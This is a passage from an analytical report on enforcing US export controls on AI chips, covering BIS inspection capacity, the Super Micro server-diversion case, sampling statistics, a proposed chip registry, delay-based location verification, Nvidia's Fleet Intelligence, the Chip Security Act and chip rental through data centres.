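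Avellar and Grunewald describe a more thorough inspection, which BIS or an outside auditor could carry out. Before the visit, the data centre's owner submits the licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, the delivery records and the names of the people who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, compare them with the owner's equipment database and take photographs that record the time and place. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but costly and invasive, and would reserve it for high-risk exports.

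### Few inspectors for many sites

BIS does not have the staff to make such visits routine. The best public figures are from 2024, and exports of AI chips have grown a great deal since then.

| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| BIS budget | $191 million | December 2024 |
| Budget request | $450 million | Fiscal 2027 |
| Export control officers abroad | 11, in nine countries | June 2024 |
| End-use checks related to Russia | 1,304, or about 650 a year | Fiscal 2022 and 2023 |
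| Licensing workload | More than 40,000 a year, double the 2012 level | 2023 |

The 11 officers worked in Germany, Finland, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, India, China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore. Of the five countries in BIS's November 2026 rule on diversion risk, only Singapore had its own officer, although officers also cover the area around their posts.

For countries outside those areas, BIS sends a "Sentinel" team of two agents, who usually make 25 to 30 checks in a week. At five or six companies a day, they can establish that a firm exists but can hardly examine thousands of chips. In 2024 BIS could check such a country only once every two or three years. In fiscal 2022 and 2023 it made five Russia-related checks in Armenia and none in Georgia, though both countries' chip imports from the four companies in the Senate inquiry had risen sharply.

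BIS can make so few visits that it has to choose its targets well, and its computer systems made this harder. The core systems that the subcommittee's staff examined in August 2024 dated from 2006. Licensing officers could search for only one company at a time, and in some fields a search for "Inc." could miss a company listed as "Incorporated". BIS estimated that modernising the systems would cost $100 million.

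The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal 2027, more than twice the 2024 budget. The money would help, because BIS officials told the subcommittee that they would make significantly more checks if they could hire more officers. But Avellar and Grunewald doubt that it would close the gap. They are probably right, because BIS also has to process licences, investigate violations and replace its computers.

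### The $2.5 billion Super Micro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert Super Micro servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The servers contained Nvidia chips, including H100s, H200s and B200s.

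The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user, and passed servers on to buyers in China. The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought, although people often quote it as the value of the smuggled goods. The department says at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

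As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases suggesting that the customer had enough data-centre space for all the servers it was buying. An outside commentator told Fortune (2026) that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. That seems a little unfair to the compliance staff, who asked some of the right questions but, if the charges are true, had a board member working against them.

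The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas of Super Micro servers for Super Micro's inspections. Super Micro audited one warehouse in August 2025, and some of the replicas reappeared for a Commerce Department inspection in December. The U.S. Department of Justice says surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing them beforehand, including by attaching labels and serial-number stickers. The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to the Commerce officer during the visit, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The Justice Department describes these actions as an attempt to pass the inspection and does not claim that the officer was convinced.

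Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to three counts of conspiracy (to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States) and one count of obstruction of justice. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

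On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that added a fourth man to the case, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes him as a Chinese electronics executive. Prosecutors now allege that the conspirators diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Megaspeed is the Singapore company that Jensen Huang discussed at the Senate hearing.

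Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with the three men first charged. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal investigation cleared the company's management in August 2026. This was the company's second such finding in two years.

Sun's plea establishes that he took part in a conspiracy. A jury has yet to decide whether Liaw also took part. Whatever the verdict, inspectors cannot confirm where a server is from its serial-number sticker, because the sticker can be put on a replica. If every replica has the right label, an inspector who counts labels will report that no servers are missing. A second inspector who counts the same labels four months later adds no real assurance.

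Based on the case, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and look for signs of tampering with the labels. Inspectors should also compare the credentials of the people they meet with a list sent in advance, because one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The strongest test is to turn a chip on and have it prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key built in by its maker. A replica with a copied sticker would fail this test. The test takes longer than reading labels, so the researchers suggest screening the equipment by serial number and using the cryptographic test to confirm the result.

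The warehouse should also have raised questions. The servers were among the most sought-after machines in the world and lose value as newer chips appear, so a genuine data-centre company would want them running. Inspectors could have asked to see them at work in the data centres named on the leases, because a working data centre's heavy electricity use and heat output are much harder to fake than a room full of boxes.

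### How many chips to check

An inspector who tests chips properly will not have time to test all of them, but a fairly small random sample is enough to detect a large gap.

Suppose that a share *f* of the chips on a list is missing. The chance that one randomly chosen chip is present is 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* chosen chips are all present is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

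1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 10% of the chips are missing, a sample of 30 gives a chance of 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. Smaller gaps need larger samples:

| Share of chips missing | Chance that 30 chips reveal a gap | Chips needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 2% | 45% | 149 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |

The number of chips an inspector needs to sample is about three divided by the share that is missing, so if 2% are missing, the inspector needs to sample about 150. The total number of chips at the site hardly matters, and a sample of 30 is about as informative at a site with 100,000 chips as at one with 1,000. It is slightly more informative at a very small site. If 20 of 200 chips are missing, a sample of 30 has a 97% chance of including at least one of them.

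The formula assumes that the inspector picks each chip separately. AI chips usually sit eight to a server, and a diverter is likely to take whole servers. An inspector who saves time by checking every chip in four servers covers 32 chips but makes only four independent draws. If 10% of the servers are missing, the chance of finding a missing server is 34%. Checking one chip in each of 30 servers would be much better.

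It also assumes that the inspector can recognise a fake. If replicas stand in for all the missing chips and the inspector spots each one with probability *d*, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*. When 10% of the chips are missing, an inspector who spots half the fakes has a 79% chance, not 96%, of finding one in a sample of 30. An inspector who only reads labels might spot none, however large the sample. At the Southeast Asian warehouses, the problem was almost entirely one of recognising fakes. If the indictment is right, nearly everything on show was fake, and turning on one or two randomly chosen servers would probably have been enough to reveal this.

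The same arithmetic applies to checks of paperwork. In 2024, during an earlier investigation at Super Micro, a board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to evade the controls or knew of any diversion. Fortune noted that the dates in the court records imply the alleged scheme was already under way. A review of 11 transactions is weak evidence about a company with billions of dollars in sales. If one transaction in ten had been false, and the board member had chosen 11 at random and could recognise every false one, there would still have been a 31% chance of finding none.

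### A sample needs a list

To choose 150 chips at random from all those in Malaysia, an inspector needs a list of every chip there and who has it. No such list exists for resold goods, because an ordinary resale does not change the government's export and licence records.

At a single site, the inspector could ask the owner for a list of chips, but a dishonest owner would leave out the missing ones. Suppose a company buys 1,000 chips, passes 200 to a smuggler and gives the inspector a list of the other 800. The inspector could check all 800 and find every one in place. To discover that 200 are missing, the inspector has to compare the list with an independent record of the company's purchases, and chips bought from a reseller may not appear in any such record.

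Even rough information can help inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of an inspector who knows only that a company has bought a very large number of chips. If the company's building could not hold that many, a violation is likely and the case deserves further investigation.

An inspection can also cast suspicion on lawful sales. In the earlier example of the server with five owners, the distributor's records named a university that had cancelled its order. An inspector visiting the university would find no server, even though every sale had been lawful. A missing chip is therefore a reason to question the last known owner, who may have an invoice for a lawful resale.

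### A central chip registry

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create a central registry of serial numbers and owners. Inspectors could draw random samples from it, and BIS could compare it with other reports to find inconsistencies and patterns of diversion. Ideally, the registry would cover re-exports between foreign countries as well as exports from the United States. The researchers concede that this would take more cooperation from foreign sellers and governments than BIS may be able to get.

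The registry would need to record at least each chip's serial number, current owner and location. Chip makers could easily create the first entries from their sales records. Server makers could add the number of the server that contains each chip. Keeping the entries up to date after that would be the hard part.

One solution would be to make each registered owner responsible for a chip until the next owner confirms receipt. A reseller that sold a server off the books would remain its registered owner, and BIS could ask the reseller to produce it. Honest resellers would then have a good reason to report their sales, much as people who sell a car want the authorities to know they are no longer responsible for it. A government-run registry would also ease resellers' worry about revealing their customers, because they could report a buyer to BIS without telling their own suppliers.

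This would not stop a trading company from registering 500 chips, selling them and closing down. BIS would be left with the name of a defunct company, but it would know which chips had disappeared, when and from whom, and it could warn repair centres to look out for them. If the same serial number turned up in two places, BIS would know that at least one label was false.

For chips already in use, makers could supply the serial numbers and first buyers of those sold since 2022, but many of those have since changed owners. BIS could ask current owners to register their chips, perhaps as a condition of warranty service or of future licences. Owners of smuggled chips would have little reason to respond, so the registry would probably be least complete for the chips that matter most. It would become more useful as new chips replaced old ones. Its cost would depend largely on how many resales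 it had to track.

### Asking owners to send chips back

With a registry in place, BIS could check chips without travelling to them. It would choose serial numbers at random and ask the registered owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a deadline of 24 to 48 hours and an established courier, whose tracking records would make it harder to send a chip from somewhere else. Staff would examine the chip and return it. If a chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or never arrived, BIS would investigate or inspect the site.

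The deadline matters because the inspection is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. An owner with a month's notice might be able to bring a chip back from China. Retrieving a randomly chosen chip within a day or two would be difficult, especially if it was running inside someone else's server.

Data centres already have procedures for removing chips because they replace faulty ones, which weakens any objection from owners that they cannot keep pulling chips out of working machines. The best evidence comes from a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research centre. Technicians physically replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year, or roughly five, because of faults. At that rate, the owner of 2,000 chips would replace nine a year. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that returning randomly chosen chips would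 add only a small fraction to this work.

Returning a sample of chips for inspection would raise the number of replacements proportionally more in a small group of chips than in a large one. In a country with 100,000 chips, owners would replace about 450 in an ordinary year, so a sample of 150 would add a third. In a country with fewer than about 33,000 chips, the same sample would exceed the number of ordinary replacements. At a single data centre with 1,000 chips, even 30 returns would be more than six times the usual number of replacements. BIS would therefore do better to sample across a whole country and use other methods for individual sites.

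The 0.45% figure also comes from one research centre and two older generations of chip. Unlike replacing a faulty chip, a return request takes a working chip out of service and may interrupt the other seven in its server. Nvidia's newer systems, which combine dozens of chips in one liquid-cooled rack, may be even harder to take apart. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS keep a stock of spare chips to lend to owners during the check, which would shorten the interruption but not prevent it.

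Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could tell a genuine chip from a replica, or from a different chip labeled with the right number. The researchers would limit the first trials to a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. They rate the method as highly effective, which seems plausible for registered chips because staff can examine a chip at length at the embassy without its owner present.

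### Inspection by video

BIS could also inspect a data centre by live video, which costs less than a visit and does not require anyone to remove a chip. Avellar and Grunewald describe two versions. In one, the data centre installs fixed cameras that inspectors can watch remotely. In the other, an employee carries a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions.

Arms control inspectors have long used fixed cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, keeps cameras in sealed housings that reveal tampering. United Nations inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to watch stands for testing missile engines. For chips, each camera would prove its identity with a cryptographic certificate and stand in view of another camera, which would record anyone who interfered with it. IAEA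 cameras are not for sale, and the researchers could not confirm that the most suitable commercial camera they found also records its location and the time.

The main threat is that a smuggler might replace the live feed with video of an invented data centre, since AI can now generate convincing video in real time. During a walkthrough, the auditor can make this harder with requests that nobody could prepare for, such as opening a particular server or holding up a code that the auditor has just read out. The video should also carry a cryptographic signature with the time and place. Both precautions help, but AI video is improving quickly, and a request that exposes a fake today may not do so next year.

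An auditor on video also cannot touch anything, so a good replica can pass for a server even when the video is real. The auditor can ask staff to show the management software that lists the chips in operation, but someone could fake that screen too. Avellar and Grunewald rate both versions as only moderately effective and suggest using them to follow up on earlier visits or warning signs. Video would work better if the auditor could also verify the chips' identities electronically during the session instead of relying on the picture alone.

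In the 1980s the IAEA concentrated on inspecting facilities that countries had declared, and it failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme. It later began to consider everything it knew about a country when deciding where to look. Chip inspectors could make the same mistake, because visits, returns and cameras all depend on an address that someone has given the authorities. A smuggled server is usually somewhere else, and inspectors are more likely to find it through customs data, informants or payment records.

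### Accredited outside auditors

BIS would not have to do all of these checks itself. The accredited private auditors that Avellar and Grunewald propose for reviewing sellers' checks could also inspect data centres and direct video walkthroughs. The main attraction is that the number of inspectors could grow with the number of chips without Congress having to pay for each inspector.

An auditor who depends on a company for work may not want to find anything wrong. Public companies already have this problem with the accountants who audit their books, and the allegation about a "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case is an extreme example. BIS could reduce the risk by assigning auditors itself, changing them regularly and charging the seller or data centre a fixed fee. It could also send its own officers to repeat a random sample of the audits, and withdraw accreditation from anyone who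 had missed an obvious fake. The 11 officers abroad would probably achieve more by checking auditors than by trying to visit every site.

Private auditors would have no power to enter a foreign data centre, so the owner would have to agree in advance. BIS could make access a condition of an export licence, and could do the same for many resales in the five countries covered by the November 2026 rule. In countries where a resale needs no licence, the seller would have to include the right to inspect in its contract, and each reseller would have to include the same term in its contract with its own customer.

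## Locating a chip by its signals

An auditor needs permission to enter a data centre abroad, but someone in another country can test roughly where the chips inside are if the chips are running and connected to the internet. In delay-based location verification, a server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and, unlike an inspection, not invasive. Nvidia already offers software that reportedly works this way, and a bill in Congress would require AI chips to have some form of location verification before export.

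### From a secret key to a distance

The method depends on a private key, a secret number unique to each chip. The chip uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only a holder of the private key can produce it. A location check then has four steps:

1. A trusted "landmark" server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
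2. The chip signs the number with its private key.
3. The chip sends back the signed number, and the server stops the clock when it arrives.
4. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, then uses the time to calculate how far away the chip could be.

The number is new each time, so an old reply can't be reused. The chip's key also has to stay secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this the main security issue, because anyone who extracted the key could misreport the chip's location.

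Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms). A message has to reach the chip and come back, so if the round trip takes *t* ms, the chip is at most about 100*t* km away.

Suppose that the landmark server is in Singapore:

| Round trip | Greatest possible distance | Where the chip could still be | Places ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | Johor Bahru, just across the Malaysian border | Kuala Lumpur |
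| 4 ms | 400 km | Kuala Lumpur | Jakarta, Bangkok, Shenzhen |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | Jakarta, Bangkok | Shenzhen and the rest of mainland China |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | Shenzhen, Shanghai | Beijing |

Shenzhen is some 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal from Singapore would take at least 26 ms to travel there and back through fibre, and about 17 ms even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip that replies in 4 ms therefore cannot be in Shenzhen.

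Distance sets a minimum for the delay before a chip's reply reaches a server, but many other things can add to it. A fast reply can therefore show that the chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. A chip whose reply takes 40 ms may be in Shanghai, or it may be across the street from the server on a congested network.

The measured delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign the number. If signing takes 10 ms, the verifier can establish only that a chip right beside the server is within 1,000 km of it. The maker can reduce this problem by making signing faster, and the verifier can subtract the shortest time in which that chip could sign.

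Cables also take detours, and the equipment along the way adds delay. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, so the fastest possible round trip is 3 ms, but the signal might take considerably longer even if the data centre is where its owner says it is. A verifier who set a limit of 4 ms could get many false alarms. Export-control officers do not usually need that much precision, though. A limit of 15 ms would give owners in Kuala Lumpur ample margin and still exclude all of mainland China.

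Choosing a limit is harder near the Chinese border. Nanning, in southern China, is a little over 300 km from Hanoi, so a 4 ms reply to a server in Hanoi would not show which country the chip was in. More servers help, because the chip has to be within range of every server that gets a fast reply. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense server networks near places with a high risk of diversion.

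They also report a successful but rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100. Under their plan, chip makers would supply the firmware (the basic software built into a chip) and run the servers. They consider the cost low compared with the chip makers' profits. BIS would periodically ask exporters or owners to run the check. A server could test every chip that was online, whereas an inspector has to choose a few dozen chips from a site.

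### What Fleet Intelligence measures

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed software that could indicate which country a chip was in. According to The Decoder's summary, the software does this without GPS, by measuring delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia was more guarded at first, with a spokesperson describing a way to monitor chips' "health, integrity, and inventory". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that the company had not formally confirmed that the software could locate chips.

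The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, is free, and much of what it does is ordinary maintenance. A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on its servers. The agent reports each chip's power use, temperature, workload and errors to a cloud service, which the operator can use to find overheating or idle chips. The agent cannot change a chip's settings, and Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can see what it collects.

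The identity check is the most valuable part for export control. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, the chip signs measurements of its own configuration, and an Nvidia service compares them with the values for a genuine, unaltered chip. A replica server would fail this check, which Fleet Intelligence runs daily or at the customer's request.

But the identity check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can monitor chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and report data such as their temperature, but it can't cryptographically verify which chip is which. The prototype suggests that the H100's hardware can support a location check, so Nvidia may be able to extend the service's verification to Hopper.

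Nvidia has explained much less about how it determines location. Its technical introduction describes a dashboard that groups machines into "compute zones" by the site where the customer enrolled them, but does not describe the timing method or give a margin of error. An auditor who relies on these records will need to know whether the software measured a chip's location or the customer declared it, because a declared location is just the buyer's own statement in a more convenient form.

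Two AI cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, tried the service before its general release. By 30 November 2026 it covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small share of those in use. At roughly $50,000 each, the price implied by the Hong Kong shipment, 100,000 chips would be worth $5 billion, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue was almost $90 billion in the quarter to July 2026 alone.

Nvidia first announced Fleet Intelligence as "opt-in" and "customer-installed". But on 30 November 2026, it said that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, which it described as a way for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia will also continue its own checks at customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American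 technology’*, relayed Bloomberg's view that the programme was a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. The programme also affects Nvidia's sales partners with business in Malaysia and Singapore, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

This requirement could be useful if Nvidia compares the reports with its sales. If a neocloud has bought 10,000 chips but only 9,000 appear in Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia can ask about the other 1,000 before accepting another order. It will have more trouble with chips that came through resellers, because it may not know how many to expect. The announcement also leaves out companies that buy chips for their own use and traders that buy them only to resell them.

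Avellar and Grunewald say AMD, like Nvidia, could add the firmware and run the servers, but the only such product they describe is Nvidia's. If only Nvidia's customers had to report their chips, a buyer who wanted to avoid the check would have a reason to choose AMD. A government requirement would therefore work better if it covered every maker of comparable chips.

### Chips that cannot reply

Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage, because a chip must be installed and connected to a network before it can answer a server. It also cannot locate a chip that its owner has switched off or keeps offline. They also warn that a determined smuggler could falsify the timings, which is one reason they want a central registry of where each chip should be.

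Most smuggled chips will presumably not reply, because their owners will want to keep them away from Nvidia's servers. Some chips with honest owners will not reply either. A company may wait five months for an electricity connection before it can switch on its new servers, and a bank or government laboratory may isolate its machines from the internet for security. BIS would have to decide how long a chip could go without replying before the owner had to explain. It might give new buyers six months and let isolated data centres accept visits instead.

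Even so, the replies would let inspectors check far fewer chips. Suppose that BIS has a list of all 100,000 chips in a country, and that 2,000 of them have gone to China. If inspectors choose at random from the whole list, they need to check 149 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If 95,000 chips give fast, properly signed replies, and all the diverted chips are among the 5,000 that do not, then 40% of those 5,000 are missing. Inspectors would then need to check only six of them, chosen at random, for the same chance (1 − 0.6^6, or 95%).

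Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar combination, with timing as a continuous first check and a video session or visit when something looks wrong. Like random sampling, this works only if BIS has a list of the chips.

The export rules also cover more than a chip's location, since a chip that stays in Malaysia can still run computations for a customer in China.

### Trackers in shipments

Trackers that US authorities have hidden in some server shipments can follow chips before anyone installs them. According to a report carried by The Citizen, officials chose shipments they considered at high risk of diversion to China. There is no public count of how many shipments contained a tracker.

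A tracker has its own power, so it works while the server is off and the timing method is useless. If a crate addressed to a data centre in Malaysia travels on to China, investigators can learn its route without relying on the reseller's invoices. The route could be strong evidence in court and could identify warehouses and freight companies that deserve attention in later cases.

But a tracker reports its own location, which matches the chip's only while the two stay together. Its battery will run down, and the people who unpack or dismantle a server may find it. Officials also have to suspect a shipment before they put a tracker in it. In the case of the server with five owners, they would have had no obvious reason to suspect an order for a local university. Trackers are therefore a reasonable tool for investigating a smuggling network but a poor way to monitor a country's chips for years.

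### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) is the main proposal to make location checks compulsory. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 as part of a bipartisan group of eight lawmakers, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsors the Senate version.

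The bill's central provision would require the commerce secretary, within 180 days of enactment, to mandate that covered chips have "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification", according to the text on congress.wiki. The requirement would apply to the same three kinds of movement as the EAR. The secretary would have to use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" at enactment. Delay-based verification would be one candidate, but the bill does not name it.

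The bill as introduced would also require licence holders to tell BIS if they got credible information that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. This requirement would be clearer than the present duty to correct earlier statements. It would also give sellers more reason to avoid learning about their customers, unless they had to run the location checks anyway.

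Six months is very little time to design, test and distribute new firmware for chips in dozens of countries. In August 2025, Huizenga drafted a later version of the bill, as an amendment, that would have allowed a year (House Rules Committee, 2025).

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute version of the bill by 42 votes to none (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Legis1 counted 30 lawmakers behind it, 17 Republicans and 13 Democrats. The bill has not become law. In mid-November 2026 senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

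The vote on the bill was unanimous, but the bill's effect would depend on its wording. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reported that the bill as drafted could be satisfied by inspecting facilities, by having companies attest to where their chips are, or by using signals from the chips. Timing a signed reply would be a real addition to the present system, but a company's attestation might be little more than another end-user certificate.

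The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed chips and is a cosponsor, recalled that Nvidia's representatives reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

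Nvidia is about to make foreign cloud companies use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that it says can verify location. This is better evidence than Foster's recollection, and it makes it hard to argue that the basic idea is infeasible. A better objection is that nobody has publicly shown how well the tool works when the owner wants it to fail. Most of the experience with it comes from customers who chose to install it and had nothing to gain by giving it false data.

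### Tracking and remote shutdown

Much of the argument about location checks has been about switching chips off remotely, which is a separate capability. Foster combined the two early on, planning a bill in 2025 that would make regulators write rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Chip Security Act covered tracking but not shutdown.

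China's government was already suspicious. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. A social media account linked to Chinese state television later made a similar claim about remote shutdown.

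Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that such features would give hackers a way in, and that there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor. When it announced its fleet software that December, it said its chips also had no hardware tracking technology.

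Neither the regulator nor the state media account published evidence that the H20 contained a kill switch. But a buyer would find it very difficult to prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors does not contain one, so Nvidia's denial was unlikely to settle the matter. The Chinese government also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, which gives it a reason to sustain the suspicion. Reports of American trackers in server shipments, published two weeks after the summons, probably added to the suspicion, although a device hidden in a shipment has nothing to do with the chip's design.

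Nvidia's security argument is strong against a kill switch. If chips stop on an outside command, or stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue, an attacker who obtained the means to send or withhold those messages could disable hospitals, banks and data centres in friendly countries.

The argument is weaker against a location check, which only requires a chip to sign a number and return it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* contends that even this could compromise the systems that the chips power. The check does add some risk, because any new program that accepts messages from a network may contain a mistake. But Fleet Intelligence also connects customers' servers to an outside service, and Nvidia evidently considers the risk manageable. It sensibly reduces that risk by using a read-only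 agent and publishing the code. The remaining difference is that customers can uninstall the agent but might be unable to remove a check that the law required in every exported chip.

Supporters of the bill reply that it has nothing to do with kill switches, and the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* states that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The clause it quotes is narrower, saying that nobody may read the bill as requiring mechanisms that "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. That prevents the commerce secretary from using this bill to demand a kill switch, but it does not, on its own, prohibit a maker from building one or Congress from requiring one later.

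Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and could not connect until someone had verified it. People who fear that tracking will lead to shutdown can therefore point to a lawmaker who supports both. One can still support tracking but oppose shutdown, which seems the better position on security grounds.

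A location requirement could also affect the legal trade with China. The bill as introduced applies to exports to any foreign country, so it would apparently cover the H200s that BIS may now license for Chinese customers. Those buyers would have to accept American chips that could report their location, and Beijing might tell them to refuse. Chinese companies that obtained the same chips illegally could keep them offline.

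## Known owners and unknown users: data centres that rent out chips

An invoice, an inspection and a location check can all correctly show that a chip is in a Malaysian data centre while a company in China uses it over the internet. Until November 2026, lawyers generally understood American export controls to allow this kind of rental, even when selling the chips to the same company would have required a licence. The difference between renting and selling matters in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US authorities are investigating.

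### What a data centre knows about its tenants

A company that rents out chips buys servers, installs them in a building with enough power and cooling, and sells access to them. A large tenant, such as an AI developer, may reserve hundreds of servers for a year or more and run them almost as if it owned them. A small tenant may rent a single chip by the hour through a website and pay by card. Other customers never deal with the chips, because they pay for answers from a model that someone else runs.

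The data-centre company has the tenant's name, billing address and payment details. It measures usage for billing, and can see how much electricity each server draws and how much data goes in and out. It usually cannot see what the tenant is computing, and most tenants would object if it could. For example, a bank that rents chips to analyse its customers' accounts does not want the data-centre company to read those accounts.

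Tenants can also sublet. Suppose a company in Malaysia owns 2,000 H100s and rents 1,200 of them to a software firm in Singapore. The software firm rents 900 of those to a games company whose parent is in Shenzhen. Nvidia knows the owner and the building, and the owner knows the software firm, but only the software firm knows about the games company.

This is much like a chain of resellers, except that the chips don't move, so there are no customs declarations, freight bills or delivery addresses for an investigator to compare. Renting does make enforcement easier in one way, because a data-centre company that discovers a prohibited tenant can cut it off the same day, whereas a server maker cannot take back a server it has sold.

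### When the buyer is a front

Hidden ownership is a separate problem from hidden tenants. A buyer may be a front, a company that buys in its own name for somebody else who secretly controls it. The export rules depend partly on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company could use a front in Singapore to get chips for which it would otherwise need a licence.

A data-centre company would make an unusually convincing front. A seller should question an order for 600 AI servers from a property company, but the same order is normal for a data-centre company. The company may also have a real building, engineers and some tenants, which would satisfy a visitor.

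Corporate records can reveal control through shares, if the registered shareholders are the true ones. They are much less useful if control comes through a loan, or through a contract that gives one customer all the computing power. Such a contract is weak evidence on its own that the data centre's owner is a front for the customer. OpenAI, for example, is leasing an entire campus in Ohio, and its landlord is not suspected of being a front. A seller can learn more by asking who bears the loss if the chips become obsolete, who keeps them when the contract ends and who can decide to move them. If the answer to all three questions is the customer, then the customer looks more like the real buyer.

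### Megaspeed, 2024 to 2026

The most reliable public account of the case is a joint statement that the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued on 16 November. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean law-enforcement officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

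The statement confirms the investigation but does not disclose the result of the check, how many chips Megaspeed had, which companies supplied them or whether any were missing. Agents who found every chip in its rack would still have needed Megaspeed's contracts and usage records to learn who was using the chips.

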